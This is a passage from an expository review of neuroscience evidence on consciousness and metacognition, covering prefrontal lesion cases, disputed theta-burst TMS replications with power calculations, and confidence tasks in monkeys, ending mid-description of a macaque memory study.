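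Visual experience includes colour, shape, movement and distance at many points, and Kozuch argues that each needs its own higher-order representation or its own part of a very complex one. Losing even a tenth of the capacity to produce these representations should therefore remove a tenth of a very large number of conscious states. He expects the gaps to resemble partial blindness, or disorders in which people stop experiencing colour or motion.

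Gaps from prefrontal damage should also be scattered and unstable, because a neuron there can take part in many different representations, and neighbouring neurons often do not represent neighbouring parts of the visual field. A patient might lack colour in one part of a scene and, a moment later, have a hole in the middle of the scene. Someone would probably have noticed symptoms this strange.

HOROR is a rich theory, so a version that locates it in the prefrontal cortex predicts gaps like these after prefrontal damage. Normal colour and shape perception after such damage would therefore count against that version. It would be much less of a problem for Fleming's model, which is sparse and need not predict the gaps.

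### What would count against each core

To refute the core of higher-order theory, researchers would need to find a patient who still has experiences after losing all higher-order representation. They would need independent evidence that nothing in the patient's brain, prefrontal or not, still represented the patient's own mental states. The mechanisms that produce higher-order thoughts (HOTs) would then be what Kozuch's *A Legion of Lesions* calls "mere HOT-producing mechanisms", which exist but which consciousness does not depend on.

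Such a case would be very hard to recognise. The best evidence that a person is having an experience is usually that they say so, and a sincere report of seeing red seems to require a representation of oneself as seeing red, which a person with no higher-order representations would lack. Kozuch raises the reverse problem, that an injury might remove both experiences and the ability to notice their absence. He doubts that prefrontal damage would typically destroy introspection completely, and suggests that even partial introspection would be enough to notice dramatic changes. That is plausible for the gaps he describes, but less so for a slight, uniform fading.

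It would be strong evidence against distributed self-modelling accounts if removing one small part of the self-model abolished experience while the rest kept working. A coma caused by a small brainstem injury is not such evidence, because the coma also shuts down most of the processing that these accounts say is needed. A damaging case would be a person who still corrected their own errors, kept track of their own body and relied less on vision in fog, but no longer experienced anything. Researchers would have to establish this case, too, without the usual kind of testimony.

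Evidence about location threatens distributed accounts more than higher-order theories. A distributed account would lose a central claim if consciousness turned out to depend on one small part of the brain dedicated to monitoring, whereas a higher-order theory could still be true if no such part exists. But higher-order theorists who accept that the representations are spread across the brain give up their most distinctive prediction about lesions. Both sides would then expect small injuries to do little and large ones to do more, so brain recordings would be needed to distinguish the theories.

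## Patients with prefrontal damage

Surgeons who treat tumours or severe epilepsy sometimes have to remove part of the prefrontal cortex. In *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014) tested seven people who had lost tissue in the anterior prefrontal cortex, the foremost part of this region. The comparison groups were 11 patients who had undergone surgery on the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, and 19 healthy people. All the operations had taken place at least six months earlier.

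### Confidence about dots and words

Each participant did two tasks, with 200 trials of each. In the perception task, two circles of dots appeared on a screen for 0.7 seconds, and the participant judged which circle had more dots. One circle always held 50. A computer adjusted the other to keep the task equally hard for everyone, reducing the difference by one dot after two correct answers in a row and increasing it by one after each error. In the memory task, participants studied a list of 50 words for 30 to 90 seconds, then saw pairs of words and picked the word from each pair that had been on the list. After every answer in either task, they rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

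All three groups got about 65% of the dot judgements right, and they needed almost the same difference in the number of dots, between three and four on average. The patients with prefrontal damage could therefore judge the dots as well as the other two groups. Accuracy was not equalised in the memory task, but it did not differ significantly between the groups there either. The groups' average confidence was also similar in both tasks, but their metacognitive efficiency differed.

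| Group | Efficiency for dots | Efficiency for words |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior prefrontal damage (7 people) | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| Temporal lobe damage (11 people) | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Healthy (19 people) | 0.88 | 1.09 |

For the prefrontal group, the 95% interval for average efficiency was 0.28 to 0.64 for dots and 0.78 to 1.29 for words. Someone who gets 66% of the dot judgements right has a d′ of about 0.82. If their efficiency is 0.46, their confidence ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer who gets about 57% right. The patients were as confident as everyone else on average, but their high ratings were a much weaker sign that they had answered correctly.

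The difference from the healthy group is clear (p = 0.001). The difference from the temporal lobe group is borderline, with p = 0.059 on one test and 0.044 on another (the usual cut-off is 0.05). This second comparison is the one that would rule out a general effect of brain surgery, because the temporal lobe patients had also had surgery. The prefrontal patients had a lower average IQ than the healthy group (96 against 112), but adjusting for IQ did not change the result.

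### One monitor or several

The patients' answers were normal, so surgery seems to have removed or disconnected something needed for confidence about the dots but not for the answers. A separable monitor would explain this. But damage to a single monitor for every task should have impaired confidence about the words too, so this selective loss favours several specialised monitors.

A single general monitor could still explain these results. Several of the lesions extended into the white matter, the bundles of fibres beneath the cortex, so surgery may have cut the monitor off from visual information. Alternatively, judging one's own perception may be harder than judging one's own memory, in which case damage that only weakened the monitor would affect judgements of perception first. The table gives this second explanation some support, because the healthy group also had a lower efficiency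 for dots than for words. Fleming and colleagues think it less likely, because both tasks required the same kind of choice and rating, and efficiency already allows for accuracy.

They agree that a double dissociation would be better evidence, but this would require patients whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy for words but not for dots. Other research suggests that some people with parietal damage might fit this description. Such damage can change people's confidence in their memories without making the memories less accurate, and healthy people with more grey matter in the medial parietal cortex monitor their memories better. The prefrontal patients may also have monitored their memories badly just after surgery and recovered by the time of the tests.

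A distributed self-model whose parts specialise to varying degrees could also produce this result. Fleming and colleagues conclude that "distributed neural substrates" support metacognition, meaning that different tasks depend on different brain areas. Each area could still contain a dedicated monitor. Their patients' lesions overlapped most in the right anterior prefrontal cortex but spread into other prefrontal areas, so the researchers can't tell exactly which tissue matters.

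The dots were bright and in plain view, and nobody asked the patients how clearly they saw them. The experiment therefore does not show whether prefrontal damage changes what a person experiences.

### A higher threshold for seeing

Visual masking tests this more directly. An experimenter briefly flashes a target, such as a digit, then a second pattern, the mask, around it. If the mask follows quickly enough, people do not see the target. Healthy volunteers need an interval of more than about 50 milliseconds to see it, according to Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*.

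In 2009, Del Cul and colleagues gave a masking task to patients with prefrontal damage. On average, the patients needed about 20 milliseconds more than healthy people before they reported seeing the target. The effect was strongest in patients with damage to the left anterior prefrontal cortex. Odegaard, Knight and Lau (2017), in *Should a Few Null Findings Falsify Prefrontal Theories of Conscious Perception?*, emphasise that the damage affected reports of visibility more than task performance.

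A higher-order theorist can easily explain why these patients have trouble reporting a brief target. The visual areas form a first-order state that registers the target, but the damaged prefrontal cortex is less likely to represent that state. *Prefrontal lesion evidence against higher-order theories of consciousness* (Kozuch, 2013) describes two other explanations. The prefrontal cortex may send signals back to the visual areas that strengthen weak activity there, in which case the damage weakens the first-order state itself. Or the patients may experience the target but find it hard to report something so brief.

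Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017), in *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front or in the Back…?*, also think that the prefrontal cortex influences experience only indirectly. They class the frontal regions as "background conditions", which affect what a person experiences without being part of the mechanism that specifies it. The blood supply to the cortex is another background condition, though a much less selective one.

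An experiment by Francisco Barceló and colleagues in 2000 makes it plausible that the prefrontal cortex influences perception indirectly. Patients with damage to one side of the prefrontal cortex were worse at detecting targets in the opposite half of the visual field, and early electrical responses in their visual areas were weaker. Odegaard and colleagues rightly cite this as evidence that the prefrontal cortex matters for perception, but these patients had impaired first-order processing, so they are not examples of intact vision without a higher-order monitor.

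The patients in the masking study might also have become more cautious about saying that they saw something. They reported seeing less, whereas the patients with anterior prefrontal damage in the dot task were no less confident than healthy people. Those patients' confidence instead matched their accuracy less well, so the two studies seem to have found different problems.

### Kozuch's argument

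Kozuch thinks that effects like these are far too small for higher-order theories, and that prefrontal patients are in fact evidence against them. His argument has four premises:

1. If a higher-order theory is true, some brain area or network produces the higher-order representations, and visual experience depends on it.
2. This area or network includes part of the prefrontal cortex.
3. Damage to that part would cause striking deficits in visual experience.
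4. Prefrontal damage does not cause such deficits.

He concludes that higher-order theories are probably false, or at least those that need the prefrontal cortex.

Kozuch looks there because the prefrontal cortex supervises activity in the rest of the brain. For example, it is essential to working memory, which keeps a few items in mind for a short time. To keep something seen in mind, the brain has to select a visual state to retain, and it plausibly has to represent that state in order to select it. Kozuch admits that this is not proof.

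The evidence that vision survives prefrontal damage comes mainly from old surgical cases. In 1949, Robert Heath and colleagues published a study of 23 psychiatric patients, whom they examined before and after surgeons removed various prefrontal areas on both sides. They tested acuity with eye charts and looked for blind spots by presenting small white objects against a black screen in a candlelit room. They found no blind spots, loss of acuity or abnormal colour vision, and none of the patients reported a change in their visual experience. Three of the 23 had lost tissue in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, where several higher-order theorists would expect to find the monitor.

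In 1935, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Evans described two patients who had lost the entire prefrontal cortex on one side. Both had trouble planning and starting actions, such as preparing a meal, but their vision tested normal and neither complained about it. One of them was Penfield's sister, so he had many opportunities to notice any problems with her vision.

It is unclear whether anyone asked these patients directly if their experience had changed. Kozuch thinks doctors looking for deficits would have found dramatic ones anyway. He concedes that some people who go blind in half of the visual field do not notice until someone tests them, although the test with white objects should have revealed such a loss.

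### Replies to the argument

Mudrik challenges the claim about location, replying that higher-order states could arise from changing relationships between several regions. The philosopher Rocco Gennaro, a higher-order theorist, also suggests that ordinary experience may not need the prefrontal cortex. In his view, only higher-order representations of other higher-order representations, as in introspection, may need that region.

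Kozuch doubts that Gennaro's alternatives help. One is the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, but damage there does not clearly abolish experience either. Another is feedback within the sensory areas, which most theorists treat as the basis of a rival to higher-order theory. Feedback would help a higher-order theorist only if it represented the person's own seeing, but such a theory would be hard to distinguish from a distributed self-modelling account.

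Another reply is that anyone who can read letters aloud from a chart must still be representing their own seeing, so the area responsible must have survived. Kozuch answers that a person must represent the letter to report a "Z" on the chart, but must represent their own seeing only to report that they see it. This seems right, but it weakens his evidence. If people can read a chart without higher-order representations, a normal score does little to show that those representations, or the experiences that supposedly depend on them, survived. His argument then depends heavily on the fact that the patients did not complain.

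Kriegel suggests that a second region might produce the same higher-order representations when the first is damaged. Kozuch replies that almost every representation would need a duplicate, and that so many spare copies are unlikely to have evolved because they would require so many resources. This reply is persuasive if the representations are rich. Duplicating a sparse tag would require far fewer resources, and a brain with ten copies of a tag could lose several with little effect.

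Kozuch also doubts that the undamaged hemisphere takes over. Bradley Voytek and colleagues found in 2010 that when patients with prefrontal damage on one side answered correctly, prefrontal activity on the other side often increased. But the patients' performance did not return to normal, which it would have to do for recovery to hide every gap in experience. Some apparent recovery is also what neuropsychologists call "compensatory masquerade", in which a patient learns a different way to do the task without regaining the lost ability.

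### How a damaged monitor could pass an eye test

The eye tests may also have been too easy. Suppose a sparse monitor receives a signal that averages 0 for a blank screen, 1.5 for a faint letter and 4 for a bold one, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, and that the person reports seeing something whenever the signal exceeds 1.

If an operation doubled the noise and the threshold stayed at 1, the person would report seeing something on 16% of blank screens, up from 2%. The threshold would have to rise to 2 to bring that rate back to 2%.

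| Stimulus | "Seen" before the operation | "Seen" afterwards, with the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 2% | 2% |
| Faint letter | 84% | 31% |
| Bold letter | Almost 100% | 98% |

This person would do almost as well as before on an eye chart but would miss most faint letters. That resembles the raised threshold in the masking study. Fleming's model of awareness allows for a loss like this.

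If the whole monitor were gone, there would be no signal to exceed the threshold, and the person would presumably deny seeing even the boldest letter. A person with normal visual experience but without any prefrontal cortex would therefore refute even a sparse theory that places the monitor entirely in that region.

### The classic cases

In papers published side by side in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in October 2017, Odegaard et al. and Boly et al. disagree about whether such a person has ever existed.

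The most famous candidate is Patient A, whom the neurologist Richard Brickner described in 1936 after surgeons had removed large parts of both frontal lobes. Patient A became childlike and boastful, but he once toured a neurological institute in a party that included two distinguished neurologists, and for more than an hour nobody noticed anything unusual. Brickner's book quotes him at length, and Kozuch found no remark in it about his vision changing. Boly and colleagues list about a dozen areas that he had lost on both sides. Odegaard and colleagues object that images of his brain show that large parts of the right prefrontal cortex remained.

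The two sides also disagree about KM, a patient of Penfield's who had epilepsy surgery. Boly and colleagues describe a near-complete removal of the prefrontal cortex on both sides, after which KM's IQ rose. Odegaard and colleagues point out that, according to the original report, the surgery removed only about a third of the frontal lobes. Because the frontal lobes also include motor areas, this could be a much larger share of the prefrontal cortex. Even so, the report's diagrams show that much of the superior frontal gyrus, a long fold at the top of the lobe, survived.

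The same objection applies to the patients in Heath's study, which appeared in the book *Selective Partial Ablation of the Frontal Cortex*. A partial removal leaves tissue that could still do the monitoring.

Two more recent cases are harder to dismiss. A young man fell on an iron spike that went through both frontal lobes and damaged many prefrontal areas, including part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides. He later married, raised two children and worked, and he never complained about his perception. A young woman with massive prefrontal damage on both sides had the usual problems with planning and control, but her perception was intact. However, Boly and colleagues do not list every prefrontal area as damaged on both sides in either person, so neither case amounts to a complete loss of the prefrontal cortex.

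Odegaard and colleagues offer their own counterexamples, from patients tested by Robert Knight, a coauthor. These patients had lost nearly all of the lateral prefrontal cortex on both sides, and they often seemed almost completely disconnected from the world. Few detailed reports of such patients exist because they often cannot take part in formal tests.

But people who do not respond may still have experiences. Severe damage to the anterior cingulate cortex can cause akinetic mutism, in which a person looks awake and follows people with their eyes but does not speak or act. Some who recover remember being aware of their surroundings. One woman said she had followed conversations but had "nothing to say". Others remember nothing, which could mean that they had no experiences or that they formed no memories. Kozuch suspects that one of Knight's patients was in a similar condition.

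There is therefore little evidence from the patients who would best test the theories, those who have lost nearly all of their prefrontal cortex, because they can seldom describe anything. Patients who can describe their vision usually have some prefrontal cortex left.

Odegaard and colleagues offer another explanation for the modest effects of partial damage. Many prefrontal neurons jointly represent any one thing, so an injury may have to destroy a lot of them before it seriously disrupts perception. This makes normal vision after a small injury less of a problem for prefrontal theories. It also brings those theories closer to distributed self-modelling accounts. The main remaining difference is whether the relevant neurons are all in the prefrontal cortex.

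Boly and colleagues argue that the basis of consciousness is at the back of the cortex. Damage there can remove specific kinds of experience, such as colour, but they find little evidence that frontal damage does the same. They also cite a study of people who were still in a vegetative state (awake but with no sign of awareness) a year after a head injury. In 98% of them, the injury had damaged the fibres that connect the back halves of the two hemispheres. Frontal damage did not predict who would remain in that state.

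Even if experience survives without the prefrontal cortex, this does not favour distributed self-modelling over other theories. Recurrent processing theory predicts the same result without positing a self-model.

### How much experience has a patient lost?

In *Underwhelming force*, Kozuch re-examined the studies that higher-order theorists cite and counted the experiences that the patients seem to have lost. He argues that damage to the source of higher-order representations should remove a great many experiences. In the masking task, patients who missed the target still saw the mask and the background, and they saw the background's colour where the target had been. They lost at most two experiences, of the target's shape and of which character it was, and the patients who judged dots lost none.

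He concludes that these studies do not support higher-order theories. He does not claim that the studies refute the theories, because they may not cover every prefrontal area that could produce the representations, and he can't yet rule out that the prefrontal cortex is unusually resilient. This conclusion is more modest than his earlier one, though he still thinks a wider survey of patients could make the stronger case.

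Counting lost experiences works best against rich theories. Kozuch also applies the count to sparse theories, in which the higher-order state only points to a visual state, because he expects any visual state without a pointer to drop out of experience. But damage might make the pointing slightly less reliable everywhere, as with the monitor in the example above, and someone looking for missing colours or shapes would then find nothing wrong. A fairer test of a sparse theory would have prefrontal patients rate the visibility of many faint stimuli, with their accuracy matched to that of healthy people.

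Kozuch considers hemispatial neglect the most promising lesion evidence for higher-order theories. People with this disorder often fail to notice things on one side, usually the left, and may eat from only half of a plate. It usually follows parietal damage and more rarely prefrontal damage. But many researchers regard it as a disorder of attention. If neglect came from damage to a higher-order monitor, damage to the monitor on both sides of the brain should cause a loss across the whole visual field, and Kozuch knows of no such case.

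His argument most threatens theories that require a sophisticated higher-order representation. If the brain has to represent a state in concepts, and as belonging to oneself, few regions outside the prefrontal cortex look capable of it. *A Legion of Lesions* puts the recent views of Brown and LeDoux in this group. In Fleming's model, the brain needs only to estimate whether something is there, and the parietal cortex helps produce that estimate. A patient who loses the prefrontal cortex but keeps the parietal cortex might therefore still have a working monitor.

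## Magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex

Magnetic stimulation disturbs a healthy person's cortex for only a few minutes, so other regions have much less time to take over than they do after an injury.

In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), an experimenter sends brief pulses of current through a coil held against the scalp. Each pulse creates a changing magnetic field that passes through the skull and induces small electric currents in the cortex below. Continuous theta-burst stimulation delivers the pulses in bursts of three, with 20 milliseconds between pulses and a new burst every 200 milliseconds. A typical dose is 100 bursts, which take 20 seconds. In the motor cortex, where researchers can measure the effect from muscle twitches, this stimulation lowers excitability for up to about 20 minutes.

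Volunteers do the task after the stimulation has ended, so the coil's noise and the facial twitches it causes don't distract them. Each person can also serve as their own comparison. But the stimulation only dampens activity in a region, and it is hard to know by how much. Experimenters usually set the strength at 80% of the weakest pulse to the motor cortex that reliably makes a tensed hand muscle twitch, and the prefrontal cortex may respond differently.

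### The original experiment

In *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal cortex impairs metacognitive visual awareness* (2010), Rounis, Maniscalco and colleagues stimulated the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides in 20 healthy people. On each trial, a square and a diamond appeared for 33 milliseconds, one on each side of a central cross, followed by a mask. Participants reported which shape was on which side and whether the shapes looked clear or unclear compared with those on other trials. A computer adjusted the contrast to keep accuracy near 75%. Everyone did the task before and after real stimulation, and before and after sham stimulation.

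The researchers measured metacognition as meta-d′ minus d′, which is zero for an ideal observer and negative for someone whose ratings lose information. This score fell by about 0.4 more with real stimulation than with sham stimulation. In a simulation built to match these results, d′ stayed at about 1.7 while meta-d′ fell from 1.56 to 1.17, which lowered metacognitive efficiency from 0.92 to 0.68.

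The computer would have raised the contrast if stimulation had worsened vision, so constant accuracy does not prove that vision was unharmed. But the average contrast fell after both real and sham stimulation, probably because people improved with practice. People also rated fewer shapes as clear after both kinds of stimulation. Real stimulation therefore seems to have made the ratings less informative without making the shapes look fainter overall.

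### Two attempts to repeat it

Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, tried to replicate the result with the original software but made several changes. Participants rated their confidence instead of clarity, and the control condition was real stimulation of the vertex, the top of the head, because people can easily tell sham stimulation from real stimulation.

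Their first experiment divided 90 volunteers into five groups by stimulation site. They excluded 37 people, 27 of them because a hit rate or false-alarm rate, for either the answers or the confidence ratings, was below 0.05 or above 0.95. The others had low accuracy or problems with the stimulation. This left 12 of 17 people in the dorsolateral group and 12 of 18 in the vertex group. The change in metacognition differed between these groups by only 0.06, or 0.09 standard deviations, and in the opposite direction from the original result. Stimulating the parietal cortex had no detectable effect either.

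In the second experiment, 27 people received dorsolateral stimulation on the first day. Anyone whose score changed by more than 0.4, up or down, returned for vertex stimulation and could then have up to two more sessions. Of the 17 people left after exclusions, three had got worse by about 0.4 and four had got better. Six of these seven also changed substantially after vertex stimulation, so the cut-off seems to have selected mostly noise.

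The average change on the first day was +0.07. The 17 individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.55, which gives a 95% interval from roughly −0.22 to +0.35. The original experiment found a drop of 0.35 after dorsolateral stimulation, well outside that interval. A drop half as large would fall inside it, so the second experiment is decent evidence against an effect of the original size but not against a smaller one.

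### The dispute over exclusions

When Bor and colleagues put the participants with extreme rates back into the analysis of the first experiment, they found a significant impairment (p = 0.037 on a one-tailed test, with an effect of 0.62 standard deviations). They called this result invalid. The z-scores behind d′ and meta-d′ grow without limit as a rate approaches 0 or 1. Going from 98% to 99% changes z about eleven times as much as going from 50% to 51%, so a few careless key presses can produce an enormous meta-d′. The rule that excluded these participants would also have excluded 13 of the original 20.

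Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters (2018) replied with simulations in *On a 'failed' attempt to manipulate visual metacognition with transcranial magnetic stimulation*. They created one population in which stimulation impaired metacognition as much as in the original experiment and another in which it had no effect, then ran 1,000 simulated experiments on each. For Bor's first experiment, the false positive rate was 4.6% without exclusions and 4.8% with them, so the exclusions did not reduce false positives.

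They also found that every design had low power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect. The first replication had 30% power without exclusions and 41% with them. The second had 31% after exclusions, and the original experiment had 31% without any. Testing all 27 people in the original, simpler design would have raised the power to 57% after exclusions.

In simulations, a significant result that disappeared after exclusions was about three times as common when the effect was real (8.9%) as when it was not (2.9%). Ruby and colleagues therefore conclude that someone who was initially 50% sure that the effect exists should become 75% sure after seeing this pattern.

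This figure is too generous. It is based only on the changes in significance, not on where the difference came from. With everyone included, the vertex group improved by 0.45, while the dorsolateral group fell by only 0.29. In *Response to Ruby et al* (2018), Bor, Barrett and colleagues add that the difference was no longer significant when they calculated meta-d′ in two other ways, even with nobody excluded (p = 0.66 and 0.65). A test that does not assume a bell curve gave p = 0.19. They also argue that a measurement which no longer reflects metacognition should be excluded, whatever the effect on the false-positive rate.

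The null result is also weak evidence, though. With 41% power, the first replication would miss a real effect 59% of the time, and it would correctly find no effect about 95% of the time if there were none. Its null result should therefore lower a 50% starting probability that the effect is real only to about 38%. Both sides agree that the original experiment and the replications were too small.

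### Faces and illusory shapes

Both teams had positioned the coil by measuring five centimetres forward from the spot where stimulation moved the hand, without using brain scans. This method can target different parts of the prefrontal cortex in different people. Lapate, Samaha and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual metacognition of human faces is causally supported*, used each person's scan to find a site in the left lateral prefrontal cortex, and compared stimulation there with stimulation of the part of the somatosensory cortex that represents the foot. The volunteers saw faces for 17 milliseconds at six levels of contrast. In one task they judged whether the face was upright or upside down, and in the other whether it was happy or fearful. They then rated how clearly they had seen it.

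In the orientation task (28 people), prefrontal stimulation lowered type-2 AUROC at the contrast nearest each person's threshold (p = 0.027, effect of 0.44 standard deviations). Accuracy and average visibility did not change, but people rated the faces as clearer than before when their answers were wrong. Meta-d′ minus d′ fell by less, and the fall was not significant (0.33 standard deviations, p = 0.094), although the effect on this measure also varied with contrast. Each contrast had only 24 trials, which is very few for estimating metacognition.

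In 32 people, no measure showed an impairment for emotion. A direct comparison of the two tasks was significant only for efficiency across all contrasts (p = 0.034), so the study provides at most weak evidence of a selective loss.

Martin, Lane and Hsu planned a larger replication, and *Royal Society Open Science* accepted their protocol in advance, with a required sample of 62. According to the notice for *Prefrontal-Parietal-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness* (2022), they withdrew the protocol after recruiting 20 participants, because of Covid-19 and the end of their funding. *DLPFC-PPC-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness* (Martin, Lane and Hsu, 2022) reports the work they completed. They analysed 21 of the 33 people who finished, excluding the other 12 mostly for low accuracy.

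Martin and colleagues used the original shapes and also Kanizsa figures, in which notched discs at the corners create the illusion of a square or diamond. Dorsolateral stimulation did not impair metacognition for the real shapes. It did impair metacognition for the illusory shapes, by 0.42 standard deviations, once they had removed one outlier. That result is significant in a one-tailed test but would not be in a two-tailed one. They suggest that the dorsolateral cortex supplies expectations about what is there, which matter more when the shape is an illusion. If so, it may contribute to metacognition without doing any monitoring.

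| Experiment | Task | People analysed | Metacognition after prefrontal stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounis and colleagues | Shapes, clarity | 20 of 20 | Lower, by 0.69 standard deviations |
| Bor and colleagues, first | Shapes, confidence | 24 of 35 in the two relevant groups | No clear change (0.09 higher) |
| Bor and colleagues, second | Shapes, confidence | 17 of 27 | No clear change |
| Lapate and colleagues | Face orientation, clarity | 28 of 34 | Lower, by 0.33 to 0.44 |
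| Lapate and colleagues | Face emotion, clarity | 32 of 34 | No clear change |
| Martin and colleagues | Real shapes, clarity | 21 of 35 | No clear change (0.22 higher) |
| Martin and colleagues | Illusory shapes, clarity | 20 of 35 | Lower, by 0.42 |

The three lower results all come from experiments that asked about clarity. Ruby and colleagues had suggested that stimulation might affect clarity ratings more than confidence ratings, but Martin and colleagues also asked about clarity and found no effect for the original shapes. However, they used much weaker pulses on the prefrontal cortex than on their other sites, because it is closer to the scalp and they adjusted the strength for distance.

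### Evidence in one area, confidence in another

In *Distinguishing the Roles of Dorsolateral and Anterior PFC in Visual Metacognition*, Shekhar and Rahnev (2018) stimulated two prefrontal areas while people formed their confidence judgements. Pulses to the dorsolateral area lowered confidence but left it just as informative. Pulses to the anterior area made confidence more informative, though only in the second half of each block of trials.

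They proposed that the dorsolateral area passes on the strength of the visual evidence and the anterior area turns it into a level of confidence. Suppose that the signal passed on averages 2 after correct answers and 1 after errors, with a noise standard deviation of 1, and that the anterior area produces a "sure" response whenever the signal exceeds 1.5. The person is then sure after 69% of correct answers and 31% of errors, and the type-2 AUROC is 0.76. If stimulation weakens every signal by 0.5, the person becomes less confident, and these rates fall to 50% and 16%, but they can still tell their correct answers from their errors equally well, with an AUROC of 0.76.

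Now suppose that the anterior area adds its own noise, also with a standard deviation of 1. This lowers the AUROC to 0.69. Stimulation that reduced this noise would raise the AUROC again, which is roughly how Shekhar and Rahnev explain the improvement. If the area were lost altogether, nothing would turn the evidence into confidence, so the model can also accommodate the findings from patients with anterior prefrontal damage. But a model that allows anterior disruption either to improve or to impair metacognition is hard to refute until someone specifies in advance which will happen.

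The dorsolateral results are also hard to reconcile. Rounis and Lapate found that stimulation made ratings less informative, whereas Shekhar and Rahnev found that it only lowered them. Lapate and colleagues point out that their site and the original left-hand site lie further back and to the side than Shekhar and Rahnev's, and have stronger connections with the visual cortex. They add that disturbing the evidence could also impair confidence at later stages of processing. In the example above, a pulse that made the signal noisier instead of weaker would have this effect.

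A two-stage chain would be evidence against a metacognitive module in a single area, but the two areas could together form a separate module. The chain would then have to be unnecessary for the answers themselves, as the unchanged accuracy suggests. However, the dorsolateral area also serves working memory and perhaps expectation, so it is unlikely to be a dedicated monitor, and the anterior area is the better candidate.

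### Other sites and recent experiments

Stimulating regions outside the prefrontal cortex can also change confidence. In *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence*, Fleming, Maniscalco and colleagues (2014) disrupted confidence with single pulses to the premotor cortex, which prepares movements. Magnetic stimulation of the precuneus, on the inner surface of the parietal lobe, impairs metacognition for memory but not for perception. Together with the selective loss in the prefrontal patients, this result comes close to a double dissociation, though the evidence combines two methods and two groups of people.

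The largest recent theta-burst experiment, *Prior Expectations Bias Confidence Judgments Through Parietal Alpha‐Band Modulation* (2026), gave stimulation of the right parietal cortex to 44 people and sham stimulation to another 44. Cues about what to expect shifted people's confidence, and stimulation reduced this shift without changing how well confidence tracked accuracy.

Researchers have also applied weak electric currents through the scalp. In *Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias*, Mattes and Soutschek (2025) lowered confidence without affecting accuracy. *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation over the Orbitofrontal Cortex Enhances Self-Reported Confidence* (2025) reports higher but less informative confidence. In *Frontopolar Cortex Interacts With Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex to Causally Guide Metacognition* (2025), an alternating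 current weakened the confidence-related coupling between the foremost part of the prefrontal cortex and the dorsolateral area, as expected from a two-stage chain. Because these currents spread widely through the head, the studies are poor evidence about exact locations.

The review *The neurological implications of metacognition* (2026) treats it as established that disrupting the lateral prefrontal cortex impairs metacognition but not accuracy. This is premature because the closest replications of the original experiment found no such effect, and nobody appears to have pooled the theta-burst experiments in a meta-analysis.

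### How many people it would take

If the original result is right, it could be a general or a selective loss, because the participants did only one task. The results for faces and illusory shapes look more like a selective loss, and Bor's look like no loss. There is no sign of a joint loss, and nobody has tested for a graded decline by stimulating patches of different sizes in different places. The improvement after anterior stimulation is not one of the five results. It suggests that the area affects confidence but doesn't show that monitoring depends on it.

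Lapate and colleagues calculated an effect of 0.69 standard deviations from the original data, which 19 people would give an 80% chance of detecting. In simulations by Ruby and colleagues, 20 people gave 31% power, which implies an effect of only about 0.35 standard deviations. The lower figure is safer to plan with, since small experiments that reach significance tend to exaggerate effects. The table uses it to estimate how many people a preregistered study would need after exclusions. Each person would do the task before and after both real and control stimulation, and the study would have 80% power at the usual 5% significance level.

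| What the study should establish | People needed |
|---|---|
| There is a loss, if it is as large as in the simulations | About 70 |
| There is a loss, if it is half as large | About 265 |
| The loss is selective, if a second task is completely spared | About 135 |
| The loss is unequal, if the second task suffers half as much | About 530 |
| Any loss is less than half as large as in the simulations, if there is none | About 290 |

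The figures for two tasks assume that the tasks are equally noisy and that their errors are independent. A study that lost participants at the same rate as Martin and colleagues' study would have to test more than 210 people to keep 135.

Better measurements would reduce these numbers. Bor and colleagues recommend using brain scans to position the coil, a rating scale with more than two options, and several control sites. More trials would also help, but 300 trials take about 11 minutes and the stimulation wears off after about 20 minutes. A session can therefore fit only about 550 trials, whereas Ruby and colleagues say that a reliable meta-d′ from two-option ratings requires thousands.

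## Silencing brain regions in monkeys and rats

Injecting a drug directly into an animal's brain can silence a region more thoroughly than a magnetic coil can from outside the skull. The usual drug is muscimol, which keeps neurons from firing for a few hours by activating the receptors for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory neurotransmitter. It works only within a few millimetres of the injection (Juntendo University, 2018). It also spares most fibres that pass through the region, so it largely avoids the cut connections that complicate surgical cases.

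### Betting, declining and waiting

A monkey cannot rate its confidence from 1 to 6, so researchers use tasks in which animals can earn more reward by acting on their confidence. In a betting task, the animal answers a question and then chooses a high or a low bet. The high bet brings a large reward after a correct answer and nothing after an error, while the low bet brings a modest reward either way. In an opt-out task, the animal can decline to answer and take a small, certain reward. In a waiting task, a correct answer brings a reward after an unpredictable delay and an error brings nothing, so the animal should wait longer when it is more likely to be right.

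An animal that declines hard trials may only have learned that faint stimuli are rewarded less often. To check for this, researchers can let it decline for a guaranteed reward on only a random half of trials. If the animal went only by the difficulty of the stimulus, it would be equally accurate on equally difficult trials whether it had turned down this option or never had it. Two monkeys in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* (2018) were more accurate when they had turned the option down than when they never had it, so they were using something about the particular trial other than the difficulty of the stimulus.

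Betting and waiting also have the advantage of giving both an answer and a sign of confidence on every trial. Researchers can then measure how closely one tracks the other, as Fleming and colleagues point out for waiting times.

### Monkeys that bet on their memories

The best evidence for separable monitors comes from a study of two Japanese macaques, *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates* (Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues, 2017). The monkeys saw four pictures in a row, each for 0.7 seconds with half a second in between. After a delay of 3.5 to 5.5 seconds, a test picture appeared beside a symbol that meant "not seen". The monkey had to choose the picture if it had been in the list and the symbol if not, then place a bet.

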